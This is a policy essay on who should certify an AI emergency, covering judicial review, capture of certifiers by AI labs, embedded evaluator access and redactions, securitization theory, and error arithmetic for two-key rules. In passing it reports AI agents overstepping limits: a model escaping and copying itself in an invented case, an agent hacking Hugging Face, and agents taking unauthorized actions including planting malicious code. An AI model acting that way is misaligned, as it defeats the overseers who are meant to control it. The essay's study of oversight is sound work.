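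In the hypothetical case, the Commerce Secretary could sign the order on Friday night, file a written finding by Sunday and defend it in court before the following Friday. The judge could determine whether the Secretary had consulted both groups of experts, why the order did not exempt hospitals, and whether anyone at the White House had asked for an order against this lab before it reported the escape. The judge could not settle whether the chance of uncontrollable spread was 5 percent or 40 percent. The order would stay in force during the hearing, because copies that spread in that time might be impossible to recover. Congress would also need to let affected customers sue, since a lab that depends on the government's goodwill may choose not to sue.

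Judges could do much less about a Secretary who refused to sign. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the courts to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress can overcome that presumption by setting a clear duty, such as the 48-hour duty to answer a testing institute's warning. If the Secretary ignored the warning in the invented case, a judge could order a reply by Monday, but the Secretary could still refuse to sign.

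## Industry influence over the certifying body

A judge who reviews an emergency finding works from the official record, and in an AI case much of that record will come from AI companies. Their influence can begin before anyone signs the finding. Industry capture could lead a certifier to miss a real emergency or to declare one that doesn't exist. For example, a lab might persuade officials not to issue a finding about its own model, or to issue one about a competitor's.

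### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally get the regulation they want, because the state can give firms things the market can't, such as subsidies and barriers against new competitors. A few firms each gain enough from a favorable rule to pay for lobbying, while the cost falls on millions of people who each lose too little to organize. Stigler tested this on the weight limits American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers used many of them, and where railroads ran long routes and so faced less competition from trucks.

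If Stigler is right, an AI company might welcome an emergency power, because a certifier who can take a model off the market can remove a competitor. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear about AI risk to capture its regulators.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars diagnosed capture too readily, often with little evidence beyond an industry having benefited. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they defined it as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry deliberately sought and plausibly caused the change. Under this standard, officials who agree with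 a company because it is right have not been captured. In the invented case, this would apply to the Commerce Secretary if the lab persuaded him or her, correctly, that its escaped model could not spread.

An emergency certifier may never make enough findings for anyone to prove that industry has captured it, so Congress would have to design against capture in advance.

### Money, jobs and shared outlook

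AI industry money reaches elected certifiers through campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports regulation. Industry money also reaches the outside organizations whose tests a certifier might rely on. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce now assesses OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic.

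Officials may also go easy on a company that could hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later employed them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. The effect seems to depend on whether future employers value toughness or favors, and an AI lab hiring a government tester might value either.

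Shared outlook is harder to detect. The law professor James Kwak, writing about the 2008 financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's book, called it cultural capture. Regulators may adopt an industry's views because they see its people as part of their own group, as their social superiors, or as friends. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises this concern about METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. That may be right, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do on an important question.

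### Who holds the evidence

In an AI emergency, control of information is the most important way industry could capture the certifier. Even a certifier who refuses donations, turns down job offers and consults people with different views may not know what a lab's model did unless the lab provides the records.

In 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The agency then left the software out of a key report on pilot training. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A jury later acquitted the only pilot whom prosecutors charged. An AI testing body could be deceived in the same way, and none now has nearly as much staff or legal power as the agency had.

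A company can influence the certifying body without lying. The lab in the invented case could send its most reassuring logs first on Friday night, when officials had no time to ask for others. It could also overwhelm officials by sending everything. The law professor Wendy Wagner has described how companies can gain control over a regulator by giving it more material than its staff can process.

### Evaluator access in late 2026

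Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September Anthropic promised to bring evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

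Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. But it can require redactions within categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls within them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

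Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot remove them. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. It can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. The terms differ between assessors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show.

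| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| Company's power over publication | No veto; it can require redactions in preset categories | It can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | It can request redactions; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

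Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access, though Transluce will publish those requests and OpenAI's refusals. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

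Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

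In the invented case, which concerns an unreleased model, an evaluator working under Transluce's terms could see evidence of the escape but be unable to publish it. The evaluator's unredacted report would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the announced terms describe no way for the report to reach a government official.

The White House has also asked AI companies to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

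### One report with the evidence removed

METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows how much the public can learn from such access. About two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used free computing from Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, and it guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase.

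METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers, which may well be true, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that, by METR's account, has several plausible interpretations.

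Access changed what the public learned. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A certifier who had read only the public version would have had less reason to investigate further.

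A legislature has already run into the limits of this arrangement. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), conceding that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne replied the same day, asking for a copy by 11 December and arguing that commercial secrecy was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential. That is a fair answer to Anthropic's stated concern. A US certifier would need the power to compel disclosure, since an emergency leaves no time for an exchange of letters.

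Government testers can lose access too. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, which could not insist on access, test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in cyber tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. No public evidence shows that Anthropic was punishing the institute for this finding, though the timing invites that suspicion. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organizations, which might fully explain the refusal.

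### Findings against a rival

Companies can also bring evidence against one another. This may have happened in June 2026, when a report by Amazon researchers on a jailbreak preceded the order against Anthropic. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and several other technology leaders had raised concerns with senior officials that week, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). The Decoder reported that five other companies had also raised concerns, and that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, responded by calling a meeting of top White House officials. Export chief Jeffrey Kessler neither confirmed nor denied Jassy's role, and said the order rested on the government's own evaluation.

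Amazon had conflicting interests. As Rozenshtein notes, it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. It also develops its own models and might have gained if customers switched. An investor that reports a flaw at its own expense is more credible than an ordinary rival, but outsiders can't tell how Amazon weighed the two interests. The other companies' interests are even harder to assess because the public doesn't know what they told officials.

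Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. Anthropic made a similar case in calls to the White House before the letter arrived, but Fortune (2026) reports that officials still believed the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities.

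This evidence doesn't establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Whether the order departed from the public interest depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, which is still disputed, and nobody has shown that any company meant to hurt a competitor. The evidence does show that a worldwide shutdown could follow a few private warnings within days, while the public learned of those warnings only through anonymous sources.

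Warnings from AI companies about flaws in their rivals' models will probably become common. Executive Order 14409 encourages developers to give selected partners early access to new models, and the companies best able to find flaws are often those that build rival systems. Ignoring their warnings would discard some of the best evidence available. A certifier can instead require the company giving the warning to declare its financial interests, and have government testers repeat the test on other companies' models, including that company's own.

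### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The World Health Organization faced suspicion that industry had influenced its advisers. On 11 June 2009 its director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an influenza pandemic on the advice of an emergency committee. The WHO kept the members' names secret, saying this protected them from outside pressure. The declaration triggered vaccine contracts that some governments had signed in advance. The pandemic proved milder than many had feared.

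In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that experts who helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs had done paid work for companies that made them. The WHO had not published those ties. The same month, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticized the WHO for lack of openness. When the WHO finally named the committee's members that August, several had declared links to vaccine or drug makers.

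In 2011, a review committee of outside experts chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, the WHO's decisions. It noted that critics had offered no direct evidence either, but it faulted the WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret and disclosing their interests too late. The WHO had convened the review, so the verdict is not wholly independent, but the record mostly supports it. The criterion for declaring a pandemic was how far the virus had spread, regardless of severity, and the virus had met it.

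The advisers' ties therefore probably didn't cause a false alarm, but the secrecy left the WHO unable to show this at the time. It has since published the names of its emergency committees' members. If an AI panel certified an emergency and shut down a company, and a panel member turned out to consult for a competitor, the panel would face the same accusation, and the company would have lawyers to pursue it.

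### How exposed each certifier is

Requiring several bodies to agree before an emergency is certified protects better against a false alarm raised by a rival than against a lab's attempt to hide a real emergency. A company that wants action against a rival must then persuade all of the bodies instead of a single person, but a company that wants to stop a finding about itself needs to win over only one of them.

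| Certifier | How industry influence is likeliest to work | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|
| President | Direct calls from chief executives; campaign money | Elections; the main federal conflict-of-interest law exempts the president |
| Department head | Calls from companies; a duty to promote the industry; jobs after leaving office | The conflict-of-interest law; a two-year ban on lobbying the old department |
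| Expert panel | Past or future work for the labs | The conflict-of-interest law, though agencies can grant waivers; the rule that panels be balanced |
| AI safety institute | Dependence on labs for access; jobs at the labs | Permanent staff who can run their own tests |
| Legislature | Campaign money; pressure on the leaders who schedule votes | Public votes and opposition members |

Panel members list their industry ties on a form, which makes those ties the easiest to see and tends to make panels look more compromised than they are. A president's conversations with chief executives leave fewer public traces. The president and Commerce Secretary are probably the most exposed to a complaint from a lab's rival, since either can act on it quickly. The legislature is the most exposed to a lab that wants delay. The institute depends most directly on the labs, but it is the only candidate likely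 to notice that a lab has left something out.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Disclosure of conflicts of interest is easy to require but weak on its own. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure is more useful to someone with time to investigate, such as a judge. A certifier could publish its finding with a list of the companies that had contacted officials about the model and each company's financial interest in the outcome.

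Studies of patent examiners and securities lawyers offer mixed evidence for cooling-off periods. The federal ban stops a former secretary from lobbying their old department but not from taking a job with a company the department oversees. Banning such jobs would close that gap, but it would make recruitment harder for a testing institute, because few other employers need its staff's skills. A paid one-year wait for the few people who draft or sign findings would hurt recruitment less than a long ban for everyone.

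Compulsory access has clearer support, provided the company doesn't choose and pay its own inspector. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

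Current plans for AI audits resemble the system that failed in Gujarat. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. These developers will hire their own auditors, as will the six companies that made promises to the White House. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they assess. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work. A levy on the labs, with a government body assigning the evaluators,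 would copy the part of the Gujarat design that is easiest to transfer.

Government testers who work in-house have no paying client, and they can also hide their test prompts from developers. MINT Research describes a method that keeps Google from seeing the evaluator's prompts, so Google cannot prepare its model for them. But in-house testers still need access to the model, as the UK institute found with Mythos 5.1.

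In the invented case, testers would want to check the lab's logs against those of the cloud companies whose servers held the copies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the world's cloud computing, and all three have invested in leading AI labs and sell their own models. The cloud companies could therefore have a stake in the lab's survival, its failure, or both. A law that gave officials access only to the lab's records would leave out the cloud companies' logs, and one that relied on those companies to volunteer them would repeat the problem of June. Officials would need authority to copy both sets of logs directly on Friday night, before either company had decided what to show them.

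## What calling AI an emergency does to politics

Companies mostly try to influence a certifier in private, while politicians and campaigners do it in public by calling AI an emergency. Such public claims can change what a government is able to do even when they have no legal effect. Scholars of international relations call this process securitization. The standard account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose approach became known as the Copenhagen School.

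### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In their account, a speaker makes a securitizing move by presenting something as an existential threat, meaning a threat to the survival of a state, a people or something else that an audience values. The audience is whoever has to accept the claim, such as voters, legislators or other officials. E-International Relations, a website for students of world politics, explains that the issue rises above normal politics and leaders can break normal procedures only if the audience accepts the claim.

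Wæver had developed the idea earlier in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, arguing that the word "security" works like a promise or a bet, because people do something by saying it. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a "special right" to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Power holders can therefore always try to take control of an issue by giving it that label, but they risk losing authority if they fail. Communist governments in Eastern Europe relied on such claims for decades to suppress change, but in the crisis of 1989 no one in the ruling elites wanted to make one.

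Desecuritization is the return of an issue to normal politics, where people can bargain over it and disagree. Wæver's main example is the détente of the 1970s and 1980s, when Western governments, above all West Germany's, tried to make Eastern regimes feel safer so they would have less excuse to treat trade, travel and human rights as threats. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics". He also doubted that environmentalists should adopt the language of security. It might mobilize people quickly, but it suggests an enemy with hostile intentions and makes defense the state's job, while most environmental damage is unintentional, as an accident at an AI lab would be.

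### Words, power and real dangers

Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, objected that the Copenhagen School gave too much weight to the speaker's words, because their effect also depends on the circumstances, what the audience already fears, and how much power the speaker and listeners each have. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, defends the older view. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had already noted that a speaker needs a suitable position, and Vuori worries that if circumstances explain everything, nobody is responsible for raising an alarm. This concern is a good reason to keep studying speakers, but it does not rebut Balzacq's point that the same words can succeed in one month and fail in another.

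Another objection is that the theory offers no test of whether a threat is real. Wæver accepted this. He thought every attempt to define security by people's objective interests had failed, and he wanted to study how elites use the label. The theory can help explain why a government raised a false alarm or ignored a real danger, but it cannot show which of the two happened, so even its supporters need outside facts to criticize an alarm. Andrej Zwitter and de Wilde, for example, compared about 150,000 road deaths a year in 56 countries with about 5,300 terrorism deaths a year worldwide to show that governments give terrorism disproportionate attention. Past deaths are a poor guide to the risk from AI, because the danger people fear most has not happened.

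### Declaring and certifying

Vuori, following the philosopher J. L. Austin, separates two things a speaker can do. A speaker can persuade or frighten people, which depends on how they react, or can change people's rights and duties under an accepted convention without persuading anyone. A judge who passes sentence changes the prisoner's legal position even if everyone in court thinks the sentence is wrong.

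Declaring an emergency in a speech is an attempt to persuade, whereas certifying one changes rights and duties. Austin's conditions for the second kind of act are that a convention exists, the right person uses it in the right circumstances, and that person carries it out correctly and sincerely. If the wrong person tries, the act misfires and has no effect. If the right person is insincere, the act is an abuse but usually takes effect anyway. Certifying an emergency on a pretext is an abuse, which is why courts have more trouble with a certifier's false motive than with a missing signature.

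Three events of 2026 show how far declaring and certifying can come apart.

| Event | Public claim of danger | Audience | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | None when the Commerce Department sent it | One company | An immediate licence requirement |
| Order renaming AI, 29 September | None; the order praises AI's promise | Federal agencies and the public | Agencies must use the new name |
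| Senator Sanders's speech, 2 December | AI could end humanity | Senators and voters | None |

Sanders's speech contained the fullest securitizing move of the three. He said that experts warn AI "could potentially wipe out all of humanity", according to *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026). *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reported that his prepared remarks cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of extinction, and warnings from industry leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei about loss of control. Sanders granted that the fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This amounts to setting a very low threshold for action because a missed emergency would be so much worse than a false alarm.

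Sen. Bernie Sanders, however, asked for an ordinary law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that humans could not control and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Such a bill has to go through committee, pass both chambers and get the president's signature. Sanders used the language of emergency to get an issue onto the normal political agenda, a use the theory describes poorly.

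The public was fairly receptive. In a Politico poll, about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). But no vote followed the speech, and the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Gioino reports that Sanders plans to try again in January, when Democrats will control the Senate and he is due to lead a committee that can hold hearings. If the bill then advances, the change in power will probably be a bigger reason than any change in his words, as Balzacq would expect.

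High office alone does not turn a claim into a certification either. In August, Sanders quoted the CIA director as calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to Common Dreams. The director has the standing that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought a speaker needs, but the remark has no legal effect.

President Trump could certify an emergency, but after a White House summit with technology executives, he instead signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the summit. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he renamed AI "amid calls to rein in its development". According to the White House, the new name better captures the technology's promise.

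The order resembles desecuritization in replacing talk of danger with talk of opportunity, but it doesn't open the issue to argument as desecuritization would. It tells agencies not to "acknowledge" the old name, and Trump called people who still use it "the enemy". The new name also comes from the debate about danger, since "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump has said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

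The order did not change what the law covers. It defines Super Intelligence using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and leaves existing documents as they are, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. The existing definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a service that suggests films. If Congress attached that definition to the new name and then banned "superintelligence" without defining it separately, it could ban far more than Sanders wants. An emergency statute has the same weakness, because the certifier's power extends to everything its definition covers.

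Trump could change the wording agencies use but could not make others adopt it. Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would ignore the change. Giella found both names on the websites of the State and Energy departments.

The June letter was the reverse of Sanders's speech. In a private letter, the Commerce Department took two AI models offline worldwide before trying to convince any public audience that there was a danger, and the government's supporters made their public case only afterward. The Copenhagen School's model of speaker and audience does not fit this case well. Later scholars, often called the Paris School, argue that security measures also grow out of routine paperwork and surveillance, and an export licence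 requirement is a good example. A certifier who does not need to persuade anyone can act quickly, but outsiders have no chance to reject the claim.

### AI policy in China, Europe and the United States

Few studies apply securitization theory to AI. The most systematic comparison is Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026). They treat stories of existential risk as securitizing moves and ask why governments that share the alarm regulate so differently. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of each other, and measured how well connected each term was.

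In the European Union's texts, the best-connected term was "high risk", and the most influential terms concerned product certification. In the American texts, "risk" came first, "safety" tended to appear near "robustness" and "reliability", and the influential terms were areas of use such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese texts, the leading term was *anquan*, which means both safety and security and was most closely associated with "stability". The influential terms there concerned AI-generated content and its labeling. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary while regulating different things.

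Word associations cannot show what officials would do in a crisis, and the American texts included President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump has since revoked. The finding about China still matters if governments are to recognize each other's certifications. If a Chinese official announced an AI safety emergency, the danger might be an escaped model or content that the authorities thought would cause unrest. American officials would need the evidence behind the announcement before treating it as a warning about their own models.

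Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitized AI, but the tools the two found were mostly routine, such as certificates, risk assessments and content labels. Several years of talk about existential danger seem to have led to more ordinary regulation than emergency measures, at least up to 2025.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, predicts that abstract AI threats will be the easiest to securitize, or treat as security emergencies, because they meet less resistance. People who use a chatbot every day can check an alarming claim against their own experience, but they can't do that with a warning about a future system. American attitudes in 2026 loosely fit this prediction. Voters used ordinary ballots to pass 46 of 47 local and state measures restricting data centers,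 which they can see, hear and pay for, while the talk of emergency was about superintelligence. If the prediction is right, a certifier should expect the most pressure when the public has the least evidence of its own.

### Whether a certifier contains alarm or invites it

The Copenhagen School worried that the language of security could lead to excessive and escalating responses outside legal and political constraints, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025). People can use this concern to argue for or against creating a certifier.

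One conclusion is that a formal certifier would bring emergency declarations under rules. Politicians will call AI an emergency whether or not Congress creates the office, and officials who believe them will look for any power they can use. A statute can settle in advance who may declare an emergency, in what circumstances and by what steps, which are the conditions Austin thought such an act needs. Declarations by anyone else would then have no legal force, just as Sanders's had none because the law gives that power to the president. An expiry date would also set when normal politics resumes, instead of leaving that to the people who raised the alarm.

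The other conclusion is that creating a certifier makes emergency treatment of AI normal, as Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute fears. After every serious incident, reporters and legislators will ask whether the official will certify, and the official will have to defend a decision not to. Wæver's warning about power holders also applies, since the office gives them a ready way to take control of an issue. The requests could cover a wide range of issues. In his speech, Sanders also named jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being among the things AI threatens, all of which Congress can debate at its usual pace.

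Existing emergency laws offer evidence for both sides. Emergencies have multiplied under the National Emergencies Act, but British ministers have never made regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, so giving someone the power to certify emergencies does not by itself make them routine. The British law's definition of an emergency and its deadline for parliamentary approval probably explain much of the difference, although ministers also had another law that was easier to use in 2020.

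Ending an order doesn't necessarily desecuritize an issue either. After the June controls ended, Commerce's export chief still reminded companies that his bureau had tools to use against them. An expiry date ends a certification's legal effect but not the threat of another one.

In the invented case, news of the escaped model would probably leak over the weekend. One candidate might call it an emergency on television and another might call it a scare, and voters would have no way to judge between them. A signed finding with reasons would give them something to examine. It would also be the government's most powerful securitizing move, made three weeks before an election, and might frighten patients away from hospitals or lead depositors to empty their accounts. The Secretary could limit these effects by stating in the finding which services would keep running, when the order would lapse,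 and that the vote would go ahead on its usual date.

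## Combining certifiers

Each candidate certifier has weaknesses that another lacks, and a divided public has more reason to trust a finding that two independent people have reached. A legislature can combine certifiers by requiring an expert finding before an official acts. It can also adopt a two-key rule requiring two people to sign, as Betts and Waxman proposed for a nuclear first strike, or let one official issue a provisional order that lapses unless a second body confirms it by a deadline.

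### Two votes instead of one

Nobody has measured how often any certifier would be right, so all the accuracy and cost figures here are illustrations.

Suppose two certifiers are each right 80 percent of the time, whether or not there is an emergency, and their mistakes are unrelated. Either one alone would raise a false alarm in 20 percent of cases without an emergency and miss 20 percent of real emergencies. If the law requires both to agree, a false alarm happens only when both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. But they certify a real emergency only when both are right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, so they miss 36 percent. If the law lets either certifier act alone, they raise a false alarm in 36 percent of cases without an emergency and miss 4 percent of real emergencies.

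Requiring an expert finding before an official acts has the same effect on errors as a two-key rule, because under both, two people must say yes before anything happens.

Which rule is better depends on how likely an emergency was before the certifiers assessed it. If a false alarm does 10 units of harm and a missed emergency does 90, certifying is worthwhile when the probability of an emergency is above 10 / (10 + 90), or 10 percent. The "both" and "either" rules give different results only when the certifiers disagree. If the two are equally reliable, their opposing judgments cancel out and the probability returns to its starting value. The "either" rule is therefore better only if an emergency was already more than 10 percent likely.

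If 2 percent of the reports officials receive concern real emergencies, the average loss per report is about 1.0 when both certifiers must agree and 3.6 when either can act alone. If 30 percent of reports are real, the average loss rises to 10.0 when both must agree and stays at 3.6 when either can act.

A statute could therefore require a different number of signatures for different kinds of report. One signature should be enough when a lab reports that its own model has escaped, because the lab has little reason to invent the story and such reports will often be true. A company's warning about a competitor's product should require two.

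The same arithmetic works in reverse for licensing. The Center for AI Policy (2025), a research organization in Washington, published a model bill under which independent auditors would have to confirm that a powerful AI model had adequate safeguards. A new federal office would then review the audit before issuing a permit, so either the auditors or the office could keep the model off the market. If each is 80 percent accurate, only 4 percent of dangerous models would get through, but 36 percent of safe ones would be held back. Legislators who want to require two approvals need to decide whether it takes two to release a model or two to stop one.

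All these figures assume that the certifiers make unrelated mistakes, but two officials whom the same president can dismiss may vote alike. If the second always copied the first, a two-key rule would have the same 20 percent rate for each error as a single certifier, with added delay. If the second copied the first in half of cases and judged independently in the rest, the rule would produce 12 percent false alarms and 28 percent missed emergencies.

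### More experts, same evidence

A panel can be more accurate than its individual members. If five experts are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 94 percent of the time, because the vote is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong at once.

However, experts who study the same emergency usually read the same documents. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the evidence is misleading and reverses everyone's vote, perhaps because the lab's logs are incomplete. The majority is then right only about 85 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.06). Expanding the panel to eleven members would raise this to about 89 percent, and no number of experts could raise it above 90. If officials instead obtained the cloud companies' records, and this cut the chance of misleading evidence to 2 percent, the original five would be right about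 92 percent of the time, a larger gain than from adding six experts.

Misleading evidence also weakens a two-key rule. If it has the same 10 percent chance of reversing both votes, the false alarm rate rises from 4 percent to 10 percent.

A statute also has to say how to combine experts' estimates. Suppose the legal threshold is a 10 percent chance of uncontrollable spread, and three members of a panel put the chance at 5 percent while two put it at 40 percent. If the members vote on whether the chance exceeds the threshold, they decide by three to two that it doesn't. If they average their estimates, the result is 19 percent, well above the threshold. Averaging takes the minority's fear into account, but it also lets one extreme member push the result over the threshold. If four members say 1 percent and one says 100 percent, the average is about 21 percent. Publishing each member's estimate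 would at least let the official, and later a judge, see whether a high average came from several members or only one.

### Acting first and confirming later

A provisional order changes the threshold for acting as well as the number of votes. If a three-day order that exempts hospitals and banks does a tenth of the harm of a full shutdown, the harm of a false alarm falls from 10 to 1, and the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 90), or about 1 percent. This assumes that the short order would prevent as much harm as a long one, which is true only if the second body extends it whenever the danger is real. If it does, the person who signs first can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than the body that confirms the order.

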